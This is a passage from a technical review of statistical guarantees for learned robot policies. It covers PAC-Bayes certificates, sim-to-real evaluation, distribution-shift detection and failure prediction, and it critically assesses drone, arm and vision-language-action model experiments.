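The penalty helped as a regularizer on some tasks. The table compares policies trained on 140 demonstrations. Each success rate averages three training runs, with ten saved versions of the network per run and 1,000 random simulated environments per version.

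| Task | Noise error, ordinary | Noise error, *PAC-DP* | Success, ordinary | Success, *PAC-DP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can (moving a can) | 0.106 | 0.021 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Square (fitting a nut on a peg) | 0.093 | 0.038 | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Transport (two-arm transfer) | 0.062 | 0.022 | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| ToolHang (assembling a frame and hanging a tool) | 0.065 | 0.013 | 40.1% | 73.8% |

With only 20 demonstrations, the new method raised success on the can task from 78.1 to 90.6 percent, and on a task of pushing a T-shaped block from 48.1 to 54.9 percent. The higher figures are its best results across several settings of w and the initial variance. Averaged over those settings, success was 86.8 percent for the can and 50.7 percent for the block, so part of the reported advantage comes from picking the best result.

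Yeganegi and colleagues also ran the policies on a real Franka arm, where all 200 executions across four tasks succeeded. However, they generated only five action sequences per task and replayed each one ten times, without letting the policy react to what happened. Repeating a sequence mainly tests whether the arm moves the same way each time. If only the 20 distinct sequences count as independent trials, the failure rate is below 20.6 percent with 99 percent confidence, compared with 2.3 percent if all 200 executions were independent. They did not run an ordinary diffusion policy on the arm, so these trials do not show that the penalty improved performance on hardware.

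### Why a bound on imitation loss does not bound task failure

On the Square and Transport tasks, the noise-prediction error fell by more than half, but the robot failed more often. Yeganegi and colleagues point out that their bound applies to the noise-prediction error and not to the success rate.

Average imitation error gives every action equal weight, but a task may depend on one of them. A robot that copies 99 of 100 actions perfectly but always opens its gripper at the wrong time has a small average error and fails every time. A robot can also succeed with a large imitation error, for example if it grasps a mug on the opposite side of the rim from the demonstrator.

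Errors also build up. If each of 100 steps carries an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, the robot fails in 63 percent of its runs. And a small mistake may take the robot to a position that no demonstration contains, where a bound on the average error in demonstrated situations does not apply.

*LangForce* (2026) gives another example, using vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A version that saw the images but not the instruction reached an imitation loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. In a separate simulator, the version without the instruction succeeded in almost none of its trials. The scenes there also looked different from the training data, so the failures reflect both the change of surroundings and the missing instruction.

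To get from imitation error to task failure, a designer needs an assumption about the robot's physics. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove a result of this kind. Applied to a robot that always acts on its own, their argument gives

robot's failure rate ≤ expert's failure rate + L · (expected sum of action errors over a run)

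The constant L limits how much a change in the action can change the probabilities of the next state. The sum includes the errors made in situations that the robot itself reaches, which demonstrations alone do not reveal. The assumption that a finite L exists is also demanding, because Liu and colleagues measure the change in probabilities by total variation distance, which equals 1 for any two definite outcomes that differ, however slightly. If the physics is deterministic and every change of action alters the next position a little, no finite L satisfies the assumption.

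Counting failures over whole rollouts avoids these difficulties. If a single saved network, chosen before the test, failed in 100 of 1,000 random environments, one could conclude with 99 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 12.5 percent.

### Are there certificates for large vision-language-action models?

No PAC-Bayes certificate seems to have been published for the failure rate of a vision-language-action model by autumn 2026, although the literature is large and growing quickly. A distribution over all the weights of such a model would be impractical, since OpenVLA, for example, has about 7 billion. But a designer could freeze the model, as Ren and colleagues froze their decoder, and adjust only a few numbers, or test the finished model as a single fixed policy.

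Liu and colleagues come closest to such a certificate. They add a small network that predicts how far the model's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted error exceeds a threshold, the robot executes the expert's action instead. They test ten thresholds in 200 simulated episodes for each group of tasks. For each threshold, they calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate equalled the maximum the user accepts. A threshold passes if this probability is at most 0.005. By the union bound, all the thresholds that pass keep the failure rate within that maximum, with 95 percent confidence. The robot uses the passing threshold that relies on the expert least.

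This guarantee covers the model and the expert together. With the model π0-FAST, the expert supplied the action at 49 percent of decision points on average, so the certificate gives no failure rate for the model alone. The expert was another trained policy, and its training data included demonstrations that Liu and colleagues held out for evaluation.

In later tests, the combined system reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, it succeeded 78.9 percent of the time against a target of 80 percent, a shortfall that Liu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of test runs. To certify 80 percent success, the procedure allows at most 25 failures in 200 calibration episodes, so the system must have succeeded in at least 87.5 percent of them. On the three groups of tasks with this target, π0-FAST then achieved 83.2, 78.9 and 83.1 percent in testing. Three drops of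 this size, however, are unlikely to be due to chance. The calibration episodes may have been easier than the test episodes, which would violate the assumption that both come from the same distribution.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate how well a finished policy performs on a real arm. They test it on 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, then use the differences to correct the average from many more simulated objects. For the model π0, adapted to their tasks, adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for a 90 percent confidence interval of the same width by about 20 percent. There was no reduction when simulated and real results were almost unrelated. The interval applies to an average score with partial credit, such as 0.5 for grasping an object without placing it, so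 it does not bound the failure rate.

Most tests of these models on real robots are too small to give a useful bound on the failure rate. According to *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), they typically use fewer than 25 runs per condition and almost never report confidence intervals. Even 25 successes in 25 independent runs show only that the failure rate is at most 16.8 percent, at 99 percent confidence. *HAF-VLA* (2026) does report intervals, and one success in ten runs gives a 95 percent interval of 2 to 40 percent for the success rate.

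Other researchers train models to estimate their own chance of success in a given run, as in *VLAConf* (2026). This estimate can help a robot decide when to stop or ask for help, but it does not guarantee an upper limit on the failure rate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which tests similar estimates only in simulation, warns against taking its results as evidence that the policies are safe in the real world.

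## Do the certified rates hold on real robots?

On real hardware, the drone and the mug-grasping arm exceeded their certified success rates, and the box-pushing arm came close to its certified rate. Most of these tests were too small to confirm or refute a certificate. The certificates also don't cover real hardware, because the researchers computed every bound from simulated trials.

### Why a simulated certificate does not cover hardware

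The costs behind these certificates came from a simulator, which only approximates real motors, friction, contact and cameras. The same policy can succeed in a simulated environment and fail in a real one built to match it, so

real failure rate = simulated failure rate + share of trials that fail only on the robot − share that fail only in simulation

The certificate bounds the failure rate in simulation but places no limit on failures that happen only on the robot. Adding simulated environments tightens the bound but does not reduce the gap between simulator and robot.

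Even when a simulator's physics is accurate, unrealistic lighting could make a camera-based policy's simulated success rate very different from its real one. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven manipulation policies under changed lighting and camera angles. A severe change of lighting cut the best policy's success rate at grasping a specified part of an object from 80 to 15 percent.

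### The drone flights

Majumdar and colleagues flew the Parrot Swing drone at 2 metres per second through a netted area with large cylinders. A flight succeeded if the drone avoided the cylinders and the net for five seconds and then landed safely. The drone used the steering rule from the ground-vehicle study, with 100 candidate policies instead of 50. The certified success rate was 88.6 percent, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

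To make the simulator match the drone, the researchers kept the drone at a height of 1 metre and a pitch of 27 degrees, so that a simple model of planar motion would apply. They then measured its response to steering commands and fitted two numbers, one for the heading that a steady command eventually produces and one for how quickly the drone turns towards it.

The drone has no depth sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured. The policy received only these distances, and the computer sent the policy's commands to the drone by Bluetooth ten times a second. The result therefore supports the model of the drone's motion, but the flights did not test a real depth sensor, which could add noise and missing readings that neither the simulator nor the flights included.

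Failed landings counted as failures on the hardware, but the certificate probably does not account for them, because the fitted model keeps the drone at a constant height. Majumdar and his co-authors do not say how they chose the 20 cylinder layouts. If they arranged the cylinders by hand, the layouts were not random draws from the population the certificate covers.

### The mug and box trials

Ren and colleagues transferred their policies to a Franka Panda arm with a depth camera, without further training. They tested the grasping policy on 25 real mugs three times, each time with a different random seed, which set the starting positions and the policies drawn from the posterior. The arm grasped 25, 25 and 24 of the mugs, against a certified rate of 93.0 percent. The one failure involved a mug that is wider at the base than at the rim.

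These mugs did not come from the certified population of resized digital mugs. According to the published measurements, nine of the 25 fall outside its range of diameters (8.5 to 13 centimetres) or masses (100 to 500 grams). The smallest was 6.8 centimetres across, and the heaviest weighed 606 grams. The high success rate is therefore encouraging, but it is evidence of the policy's versatility more than a check of the bound.

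For pushing, the researchers used 15 boxes in three series for each version of the task.

| Task | Certified rate | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.8% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |
| Hard | 79.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 36 of 45 (80.0%) |

Two of the three easy series fell below the certified rate. Ren and colleagues suspect that the causes were imperfect images from the real depth camera and small differences between the simulated and real dynamics. The boxes may also have contributed, since three weighed more than the 200-gram maximum in simulation, one of them nearly twice as much.

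However, chance alone could explain the low series. If the true success rate were exactly 88.8 percent, a series of 15 independent pushes would have 12 or fewer successes about 23 percent of the time. At least one of three series would have a result that low about 55 percent of the time.

The comparison with simulation gives a slightly stronger hint of a gap. The same policy scored 93.7 percent in simulated tests, and at that rate six or more failures in 45 pushes would happen only about 6 percent of the time. But the simulated figure is probably one minus an average cost, while the researchers seem to have counted each real push as a success or a failure, since all six hardware rates are whole numbers of successes out of 15. A push that stops just short could count as a complete failure on the hardware but have a very low cost in the bound. A hardware success rate below 88.8 percent would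 therefore not contradict the certificate, even if the simulator were perfect.

### What can 20 or 45 trials establish?

An exact binomial interval contains every success rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed number of successes. The table gives 95 percent intervals, treating all trials as independent. For the boxes, it also treats the certified figure as a success rate. A result confirms the certified rate if the whole interval lies above it, and refutes it if the whole interval lies below.

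| Test | Certified rate | Observed | 95% interval | Needed to confirm | Needed to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 88.6% | 18 of 20 | 68.3–98.8% | Impossible with 20 flights | 14 or fewer |
| Mugs | 93.0% | 74 of 75 | 92.8–100.0% | 75 | 64 or fewer |
| Boxes, easy | 88.8% | 39 of 45 | 73.2–94.9% | 45 | 35 or fewer |
| Boxes, hard | 79.1% | 36 of 45 | 65.4–90.4% | 42 or more | 29 or fewer |

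None of the four tests confirmed or refuted its certified rate. Even if all 20 drone flights had succeeded, the lower end of the confidence interval would have been 83.2 percent, below the certified 88.6 percent. Confirming that rate would take 31 flights without a failure, and confirming the 93.0 percent certified for grasping would take 51 grasps without a failure.

A test of this size can also miss fairly large shortfalls. A drone with a true success rate of 80 percent would have about a one in five chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20 flights.

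Comparisons between policies have the same weakness. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tests robot arms on 45 matched layouts, one controller succeeded on 29 real layouts and another on 24. The difference is 11 percentage points, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.30, so chance could easily produce a difference that large.

### Repeated objects are not independent trials

The intervals are too narrow for new objects, because each series reused the same mugs and boxes. As with the resized mugs used in training, the 75 mug grasps would count as only 25 trials if a mug's shape completely determined the outcome. Shape did not completely determine it, because the arm's one failure was on a mug it grasped in the other two series.

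Counting mugs instead of grasps gives a more cautious figure. The arm succeeded on every grasp for 24 of the 25 mugs, which gives an interval of 79.6 to 99.9 percent. This interval still assumes that the mugs were a random sample, but Ren and colleagues picked them for their variety.

Several of the 15 boxes are the same wooden block in another orientation, and the published weights and dimensions indicate only ten physical boxes. The 45 pushes in each task are repeated trials of those ten, so they provide less information than pushes of 15 different boxes would.

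### Computing the certificate on the robot itself

The most direct way to certify a real robot is to measure how the policies perform on it, at least in tasks such as grasping, where failures do little harm, but this takes many trials. Choosing among 50 policies by testing each on 100 real objects takes 5,000 grasps, or about 83 hours at one grasp per minute. Even if one policy never failed and received all the posterior weight, the certified failure rate would be 10.9 percent at 99 percent confidence.

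A designer can get a tighter bound from the same objects by training entirely in simulation and using the robot only for a final test. The posterior is then fixed before the test begins, so if each trial uses a new random environment and a new policy draw, the exact binomial calculation can replace PAC-Bayes, as it can for a single fixed policy. A hundred grasps without a failure would certify a failure rate of at most 4.5 percent. However, the real trials no longer help to choose the policy, which matters if the policies that work best in simulation are not the best on the robot.

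With this method, the drone's 18 successes in 20 flights would certify a real success rate of at least 64.2 percent with 99 percent confidence, provided the layouts were random. This bound is much lower than 88.6 percent, but it would apply to the physical drone.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and robot

A designer can also keep the certificate from simulation and add a bound on the fraction of trials that fail on the robot but succeed in simulation. This requires paired trials, in which the simulator repeats each real trial with the same object, starting position and policy.

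Suppose a robot fails in 7 of 100 random trials and the simulator also fails in those 7. No trial failed only on the robot, so with 99 percent confidence such failures make up at most 4.5 percent of all trials. Adding this to a 7.0 percent bound on the failure rate in simulation gives a bound of 11.5 percent for the real robot, with 98 percent confidence that both bounds hold. The 100 real trials alone would give a bound of about 14 percent at the same confidence. The designer must finalize the simulator before the paired trials, because adjusting it afterwards to reproduce their results would hide how often the robot fails when the simulator does not.

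Few simulators predict individual trials this well. Badithela and colleagues note that repeating a real trial from the same starting position can produce a different outcome, since small changes in light or placement affect the policy. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which calibrates a simulator to a two-armed humanoid, reports that recorded actions that worked on the robot can fail when replayed in simulation, because a small error in an object's starting position can change the moment of contact.

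The *R2S-Eval* experiments compare 20 real trials per task with 200 simulated ones, but they use separate policies for the two settings, one trained on real data and the other on simulated data. The comparison can show whether conclusions about a training method carry over from simulation to real robots, but it does not measure how a given policy's simulated performance differs from its real performance.

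A simulator may also rank policies correctly but give inaccurate success rates. The simulator in *SO-101 Bench* ranked five policies in the same order as tests on the real robot, but all five scored higher in simulation. *DreamFAR* (2026) describes a learned simulator, in which a neural network predicts what the robot will see and do. Over six combinations of policy and task, with 32 episodes each, its average scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ones and again tended to be too high.

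The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes agreement about policies from agreement about individual episodes. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) finds that learned simulators can preserve policy rankings but be poor tools for correcting an estimate, and that certificates still require a representative set of real trials.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

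The method that Badithela and colleagues use to correct simulated results with paired real trials is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated score over many environments + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired environments

For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 70 percent of 60 real trials and in 80 percent of their simulated copies. If it succeeds in 78 percent of thousands of further simulated trials, subtracting the simulator's average error of 10 points gives an estimate of 68 percent for the real robot. The interval around this estimate is valid with a finite number of trials, as long as the paired and additional environments come from the same distribution.

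The simulator helps only if the difference between paired real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

In the first Franka arm experiment, the researchers tested a diffusion policy on many objects other than the tomato it was trained to move onto a plate. They averaged each object's real score over five starting positions and predicted it with the average of 100 simulated runs. The predicted and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the average width of the 90 percent interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. The researchers calculated that matching this width on the robot alone would have taken over 25 percent more trials.

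Their tests of π0 show that such a correlation can come from a single starting position. The correlation was 0.59 with four starting positions, one of which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. When the researchers left that position out, the correlation dropped to −0.05, and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The simulation had reproduced the difficulty of that position but could not predict which objects would cause trouble at the others.

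More simulation cannot make up for too few real trials. When the researchers added up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval for π0 stopped shrinking after about 5,000, because the 60 pairs limited how precisely they could estimate the correction.

The guarantee is also less secure in practice than in theory. The real objects came from a collection of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate library of 3D models. The researchers removed models with no real counterpart, but this does not make the two collections samples of the same population. If the library objects are easier to grasp in simulation than digital copies of the real ones, the estimate will be too high.

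*Sim2Val* (2025) uses control variates, a related technique that multiplies the simulated scores by a coefficient before applying the correction. With plentiful simulation and the ideal coefficient, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.59 would save about 35 percent of the real trials, and an uninformative simulator would leave the variance unchanged. But the designer has to estimate the coefficient and the remaining variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals have no finite-sample guarantee. In their simulated tests, the intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulated trials increased.

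Choosing the real trials carefully also saves effort. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) selects up to 100 combinations of camera angle, table height and object position to estimate a policy's performance over a fixed set of conditions. These trials are not drawn at random, so a binomial interval does not apply to them.

### Betting on the next trial

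*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses predictions from a bank of simulators to bet on whether the next real result will lie above or below the current estimate, and it does not require paired trials. Trials with larger bets receive more weight in the final average, and simulators that predict well have more influence on later bets.

The researchers tested the method on an arm that moved a bucket 102 millimetres. They ran 119 real trials, switching the robot off to cool for at least a minute between trials to keep them independent. Their "simulators" were simple probability distributions that contained no physics. Across 90 groups of 30 trials, most of the simulator banks estimated the placement error more accurately than an ordinary average, although a deliberately biased bank did not. This evidence is limited because the groups overlap heavily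 and come from the same 119 trials that supplied the reference value.

This method produces an estimate without an interval. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, turn it into a certificate by placing imaginary bets against every possible success rate. For a candidate rate μ, the bettor starts with one unit of wealth and multiplies it after each trial by

1 + λ · (result − μ)

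where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. If μ is the true rate, the wealth stays at one unit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent. The 95 percent interval leaves out every candidate whose wealth has reached 20.

With λ fixed at 1, the drone's 18 successes and 2 failures would give a wealth of 1.35¹⁸ · 0.35², or about 27, against a candidate rate of 65 percent, which rules that rate out. Against 70 percent, the wealth would be only about 10, so that rate remains possible. The simulators are used to suggest a good λ before each trial. Poor suggestions widen the interval, but it stays valid as long as the real trials are i.i.d.

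An operator can also check this interval after every trial and stop once it is narrow enough. Doing the same with an ordinary binomial interval would raise the chance of error. Chen and Weng have so far demonstrated the combined method only on synthetic data.

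## What can be guaranteed when new environments come from a different distribution?

An ordinary PAC-Bayes certificate does not apply when new environments come from a different distribution than the training environments. Such a shift can come from moving from a simulator to a real robot, or from thicker obstacles, a gust of wind, or bowls in place of mugs. A designer can still compute a bound by assuming a limit on the size of the shift. Without such a limit, an operator can monitor the robot, either by testing whether its performance has worsened or by training a second network to predict failures.

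### A bound for every distribution within a given distance

Let D be the training distribution and D′ the new one. The only assumption Majumdar and colleagues make about D′ is that its KL divergence from D is at most a known number B.

Suppose the cost is a failure indicator, and the posterior's true failure rate is c under D and c′ under D′. Whether a rollout fails depends on the environment and the policy draw, and the policy draw has the same distribution in both cases. By the data processing inequality, recording only whether a rollout fails cannot increase the divergence, so kl(c′‖c) is at most B. The argument extends to graded costs if we treat each cost as the probability that a biased coin lands heads.

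The robust certificate is the largest c′ for which some c satisfies both the PAC-Bayes theorem and

kl( c′ ‖ c ) ≤ B

Majumdar and his co-authors solve this as one convex program. A designer can also do it in two steps, because a larger c allows a larger c′. The first step is to compute the ordinary certificate, and the second is to find the largest c′ within distance B of it. With an ordinary certificate of 0.066 and B = 0.0819, the largest c′ is 0.187.

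For training, they use an explicit formula based on the Donsker-Varadhan inequality:

c′ ≤ B + log( average of exp(cost) under D )

They replace the unknown average with its PAC-Bayes bound and minimize the result. When every cost is 0 or 1, exp(cost) equals 1 + (e − 1) · cost, and the quantity to minimize becomes

B + log( 1 + (e − 1) · ( C_S(P) + √R ) )

For failure indicators, the robust bound is smallest exactly where the ordinary square-root bound C_S + √R is smallest, so robust and ordinary training select the same posterior and only the certificate differs. For graded costs, the selected posteriors can differ because the exponential gives extra weight to the worst rollouts.

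### The obstacle-radius experiment

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated ground vehicle. All cylinders in a course had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. In training, the radius came from a beta distribution that favoured thin cylinders, with an average of 0.49 metres. In the new courses, every radius in the range was equally likely, which raised the average to 0.60 metres. Only the distribution of radii changed, and the formula for beta distributions gives a divergence of 0.0819.

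| Training courses | Ordinary certificate, old distribution | Robust certificate | Estimated true cost, new distribution | Ordinary certificate after training on the new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

The robust certificates were all valid for the new courses, but even the best was more than twice the true cost. The policies themselves performed about as well on the new courses as policies trained on the new distribution, whose costs ranged from 0.079 to 0.083.

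More training courses would not have lowered the certificate much. The trained policies had a true cost of about 0.055 on the old distribution. Even a designer who knew this cost exactly from unlimited data would have to allow for any cost c′ on the new distribution with kl(c′‖0.055) up to 0.0819. The largest such c′ is 0.168, so the certificate cannot fall below about 0.17.

The bound is this loose because it assumes only that the new distribution is within KL divergence B of the original. It must therefore cover a distribution that makes each failing course about three times as likely and every other course 12 percent less likely, whereas the actual change of radius multiplied the failure rate by only about 1.5. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust decision-making, describes a worst case of the same form, in which the adversarial distribution reweights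 the original.

Training on 500 courses sampled directly from the new distribution gave a certificate of 0.170 (last column of the table), about the same as the limit for unlimited courses from the old distribution.

### Why a designer rarely knows B

In this experiment, the researchers chose both distributions, and the courses differed only in one number, whose density was known. An operator who moves a robot from one warehouse to another doesn't know the density of environments for either warehouse.

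Guessing B is risky because the certificate depends heavily on it. With a true cost of 0.055 and unlimited data, the bound is 0.090 for B = 0.01, 0.247 for B = 0.2 and 0.391 for B = 0.5. Small shifts in many independent features also add up. If each of 20 cylinders had drawn its own radius from the same two distributions, the divergence would have been 20 times as large, about 1.64, and the bound for the same training cost would have been about 0.75.

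The KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to environments that the training distribution could never produce. This happens, for example, if the training generator makes only mugs and the new environments include bowls, or if it limits cylinders to 1.1 metres and some new ones are thicker. The robust bound is then 1, however rare the new environments are. The divergence can still be finite if training covers situations that never occur in use, which is a reason to train on a broad distribution.

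A sample of new environments cannot rule out an infinite divergence either. If one new building in 10,000 has a glass door and the training generator never produces glass doors, the divergence is infinite, but a random sample of 1,000 new buildings would include no building with a glass door about 90 percent of the time.

Rare novelties need not matter much to the average cost, so a different assumption can be more useful. If at most a fraction ε of the new environments is unfamiliar and the rest follow the training distribution, the worst case is a failure in every unfamiliar one:

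c′ ≤ (1 − ε) · c + ε

If the ordinary certificate is 0.066 and 5 percent of the new environments are unfamiliar, the bound is about 0.113. The operator still has to justify the 5 percent, but a fraction of environments is easier to discuss than a divergence between distributions.

### Training on generated hard environments

Designers can also make a policy more robust by training it in harder environments. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues simulate possible next states under the original dynamics and pick among them with weights that favour bad outcomes. Any ordinary reinforcement learning method can then train on the resulting data. Because the method limits the KL divergence from the original distribution, the adversarial distribution contains only outcomes the original could produce, just as reweighting a training set of mugs cannot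 add bowls to it.

In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021), Ren and Majumdar start from a dataset of environments and generate new ones. They look for the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost over a set of distributions that contains the training distribution. Training therefore combines two competing searches. The inner search looks for distributions on which the current policy does badly, and the outer search looks for a policy that does better on them. Ren and Majumdar identify choosing a meaningful set of distributions and carrying out the inner search as the two main difficulties.

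Such a set can include new shapes only if its distance measure stays finite when the shapes change. The Wasserstein distance meets this condition. It measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In the obstacle-radius experiment it is 0.11 metres, the difference between the average radii. It would stay finite even if some cylinders exceeded the old limit of 1.1 metres.

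A limit on the Wasserstein distance bounds the cost only if we also assume a limit on how fast the cost can change. Suppose the expected collision rate rises by at most 0.5 per metre of radius. Then a shift of 0.11 metres adds at most 0.055, which raises the ordinary certificate from 0.066 to 0.121, still well below the robust certificate of 0.185. But a designer would need to know that rate of change, and for grasping it may be very large, because a slight change to a mug's rim can make every previously successful grasp fail.

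Generating hard environments does not by itself certify a policy. A certificate needs an upper bound on the worst-case cost, but a search for the worst distribution gives only a lower bound, because a better search might find a worse one. Designers can still use the generated environments to build a prior, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with their artificial tunnels, but the resulting certificate covers only the distribution of the real environments.

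### Raising an alarm when costs exceed the certificate

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the certificate to detect shifts instead of assuming a limit on their size. If the robot's costs in new environments are well above the certified cost, the environments have probably become harder.

Their test is meant to detect only shifts that raise the policy's expected cost above its level under the training distribution, so a change in wall colour that doesn't affect the robot should not set off an alarm.

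The robot runs once in each new environment, with one policy, so the test needs a certificate for that policy rather than for the posterior's average. It uses a disintegrated bound, which replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence and delta with (delta/2)³. For delta = 0.01, the change to delta adds about 11.3 to the bound's numerator. With 500 resized mugs, the certified failure rate for one grasping policy was 10 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the policy average in the earlier study of mugs.

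The main test works as follows. Let τ be the amount by which the average cost in n new environments exceeds the certificate. If the new environments are no harder than the training ones, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an average at least this high to

exp( −2 · n · τ² )

The test raises an alarm if this number is at most 0.05. The alternative version subtracts a margin of √( log(1/δ′) / (2n) ) from the average cost and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the certificate. Its false-alarm rate is at most δ′ plus the certificate's δ.

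A reverse test uses a lower bound on the training cost to check whether the new environments are no harder than the training ones. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

In the grasping experiment, the training mugs stood within a square 10 centimetres wide. Tests used batches of 10 mugs placed in progressively larger squares. The alarm went off at widths of 40 and 50 centimetres in simulation, but only at 50 centimetres on a real Franka arm. With bowls instead of mugs, it went off after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm.

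The drone's cost depended on how close it came to a cylinder. In simulation, with 2,000 batches of 10 courses for each level of difficulty, neither version of the test made a false declaration. Farid and his co-authors also compared the test with two standard detectors, which use only the confidence of the network's output. When they reduced the number of cylinders from nine to four, which left the expected cost almost unchanged, the standard detectors flagged 100 and 98.6 percent of the batches, and the new test flagged 0.1 percent.

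They then flew the real drone ten times in each of several conditions. The alarm went off with a fan blowing at full power (about 5 metres per second), but not in still air or on courses with fewer obstacles. A detector that uses only the network's output could not have detected the wind, because wind does not show in a depth image.

Courses with narrower gaps also triggered no alarm, although they were meant to be harder. The reported confidence of 0.81 implies that the average cost was about 0.29 above the certificate, but with ten flights, an alarm at the 95 percent level requires an excess of about 0.39.

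### What the shift alarm guarantees

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the test detects a shift. With ten mugs and a certified failure rate of 10 percent, an alarm requires at least five failures. If the true failure rate rose to 20 percent, only about 3 percent of ten-mug batches would trigger an alarm. A designer would need about 150 mugs for an even chance of detecting that change.

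When each cost is either 0 or 1, an exact binomial test would be more sensitive. If the failure rate is at most 10 percent, the chance of four or more failures in ten trials is at most 1.3 percent, so four failures would be enough to raise an alarm.

Farid and colleagues also limit what they call the false-negative rate, but this rate counts only harder environments that the test classifies as no harder, not those it classifies as "unknown". A useless detector that always returned "unknown" would therefore satisfy both limits.

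They also interpret the 5 percent limit as the probability that an alarm is false, which the theorem does not support. The limit applies to how often alarms occur when the environments have not become harder. Suppose that 10 batches in 1,000 come from harder environments and the test catches all of them. Up to about 50 of the other 990 could also set off an alarm, so as many as five alarms in six could be false.

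The guarantee holds for one batch whose size the operator chose in advance. Repeating the test after every trial and stopping at the first alarm would raise the false-alarm rate. Farid and colleagues leave a version for continuous use to future work, and the betting method of Chen and Weng may be one way to build it.

The largest practical drawback is that no one can detect the shift until the robot has already failed in the new environments. Dropping three bowls does little harm, but crashing several drones is expensive.

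### Predicting a failure before it happens

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) train a second network to predict during each run whether the policy is about to fail. They treat the policy as fixed, so the method works even if the policy has no certificate of its own.

For the drone, the predictor receives the four most recent depth images, 20 times a second. If it predicts a failure at any step, the drone stops and lands. The drone takes about half a second to stop, so the warning has to come at least ten images before the collision.

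The predictor's cost for a rollout is 1 if it misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and 0 otherwise. With this cost, the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to predictors just as it does to policies.

The drone's predictor used 10,000 simulated courses for the prior and another 10,000 for the bound. The "occluded" setting had extra cylinders hidden behind those visible from the start. The arm had to lift one of three mugs, and a hard knock against a mug also counted as a failure. The researchers saved three versions of its policy during training and used 5,000 environments for the prior and 5,000 for the bound.

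| Setting | Policy's failure rate | Certified prediction error | Error in simulated tests | Errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard courses | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, occluded obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

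The bounds were within three percentage points of the errors in simulation. They do not cover hardware, where the middle policy's error of 13.3 percent was slightly above its bound. Chance could easily produce that difference in 30 trials.

All three errors on the drone were false alarms. The researchers checked each alarm by repeating the flight without the predictor. The policy failed in 2 of the 15 standard flights and 9 of the 15 occluded ones. The predictor caught all 9 failures in the occluded flights, but with so few failures, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence. On the arm, the predictors missed two failures and raised eight false alarms in 90 trials.

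### Why total error can hide missed failures

A predictor with a low total error can still miss most failures. If failures are rare, a network that never predicts one is nearly always right. Farid and his co-authors give an example in which the state is the sum of an observed number and an unobserved one, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A failure occurs if the sum is at least 1, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. Even with unlimited data, the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts failure.

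The same problem could occur with the predictors in the table. On standard courses, the policy fails 25.3 percent of the time, so a predictor with a total error of 12.8 percent could miss about half of all failures if every error were a missed failure. For the arm's best policy, a predictor with the certified error of 8.7 percent could miss 70 percent of failures.

Farid and colleagues derive separate bounds on the share of failures that a failure predictor misses and the share of successes it interrupts. They weight each type of error and divide by a cautious estimate of how common failures or successes are. A designer can change the weights in training to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed failures. In simulation, the bounds stayed close to the measured rates over the whole range of weights.

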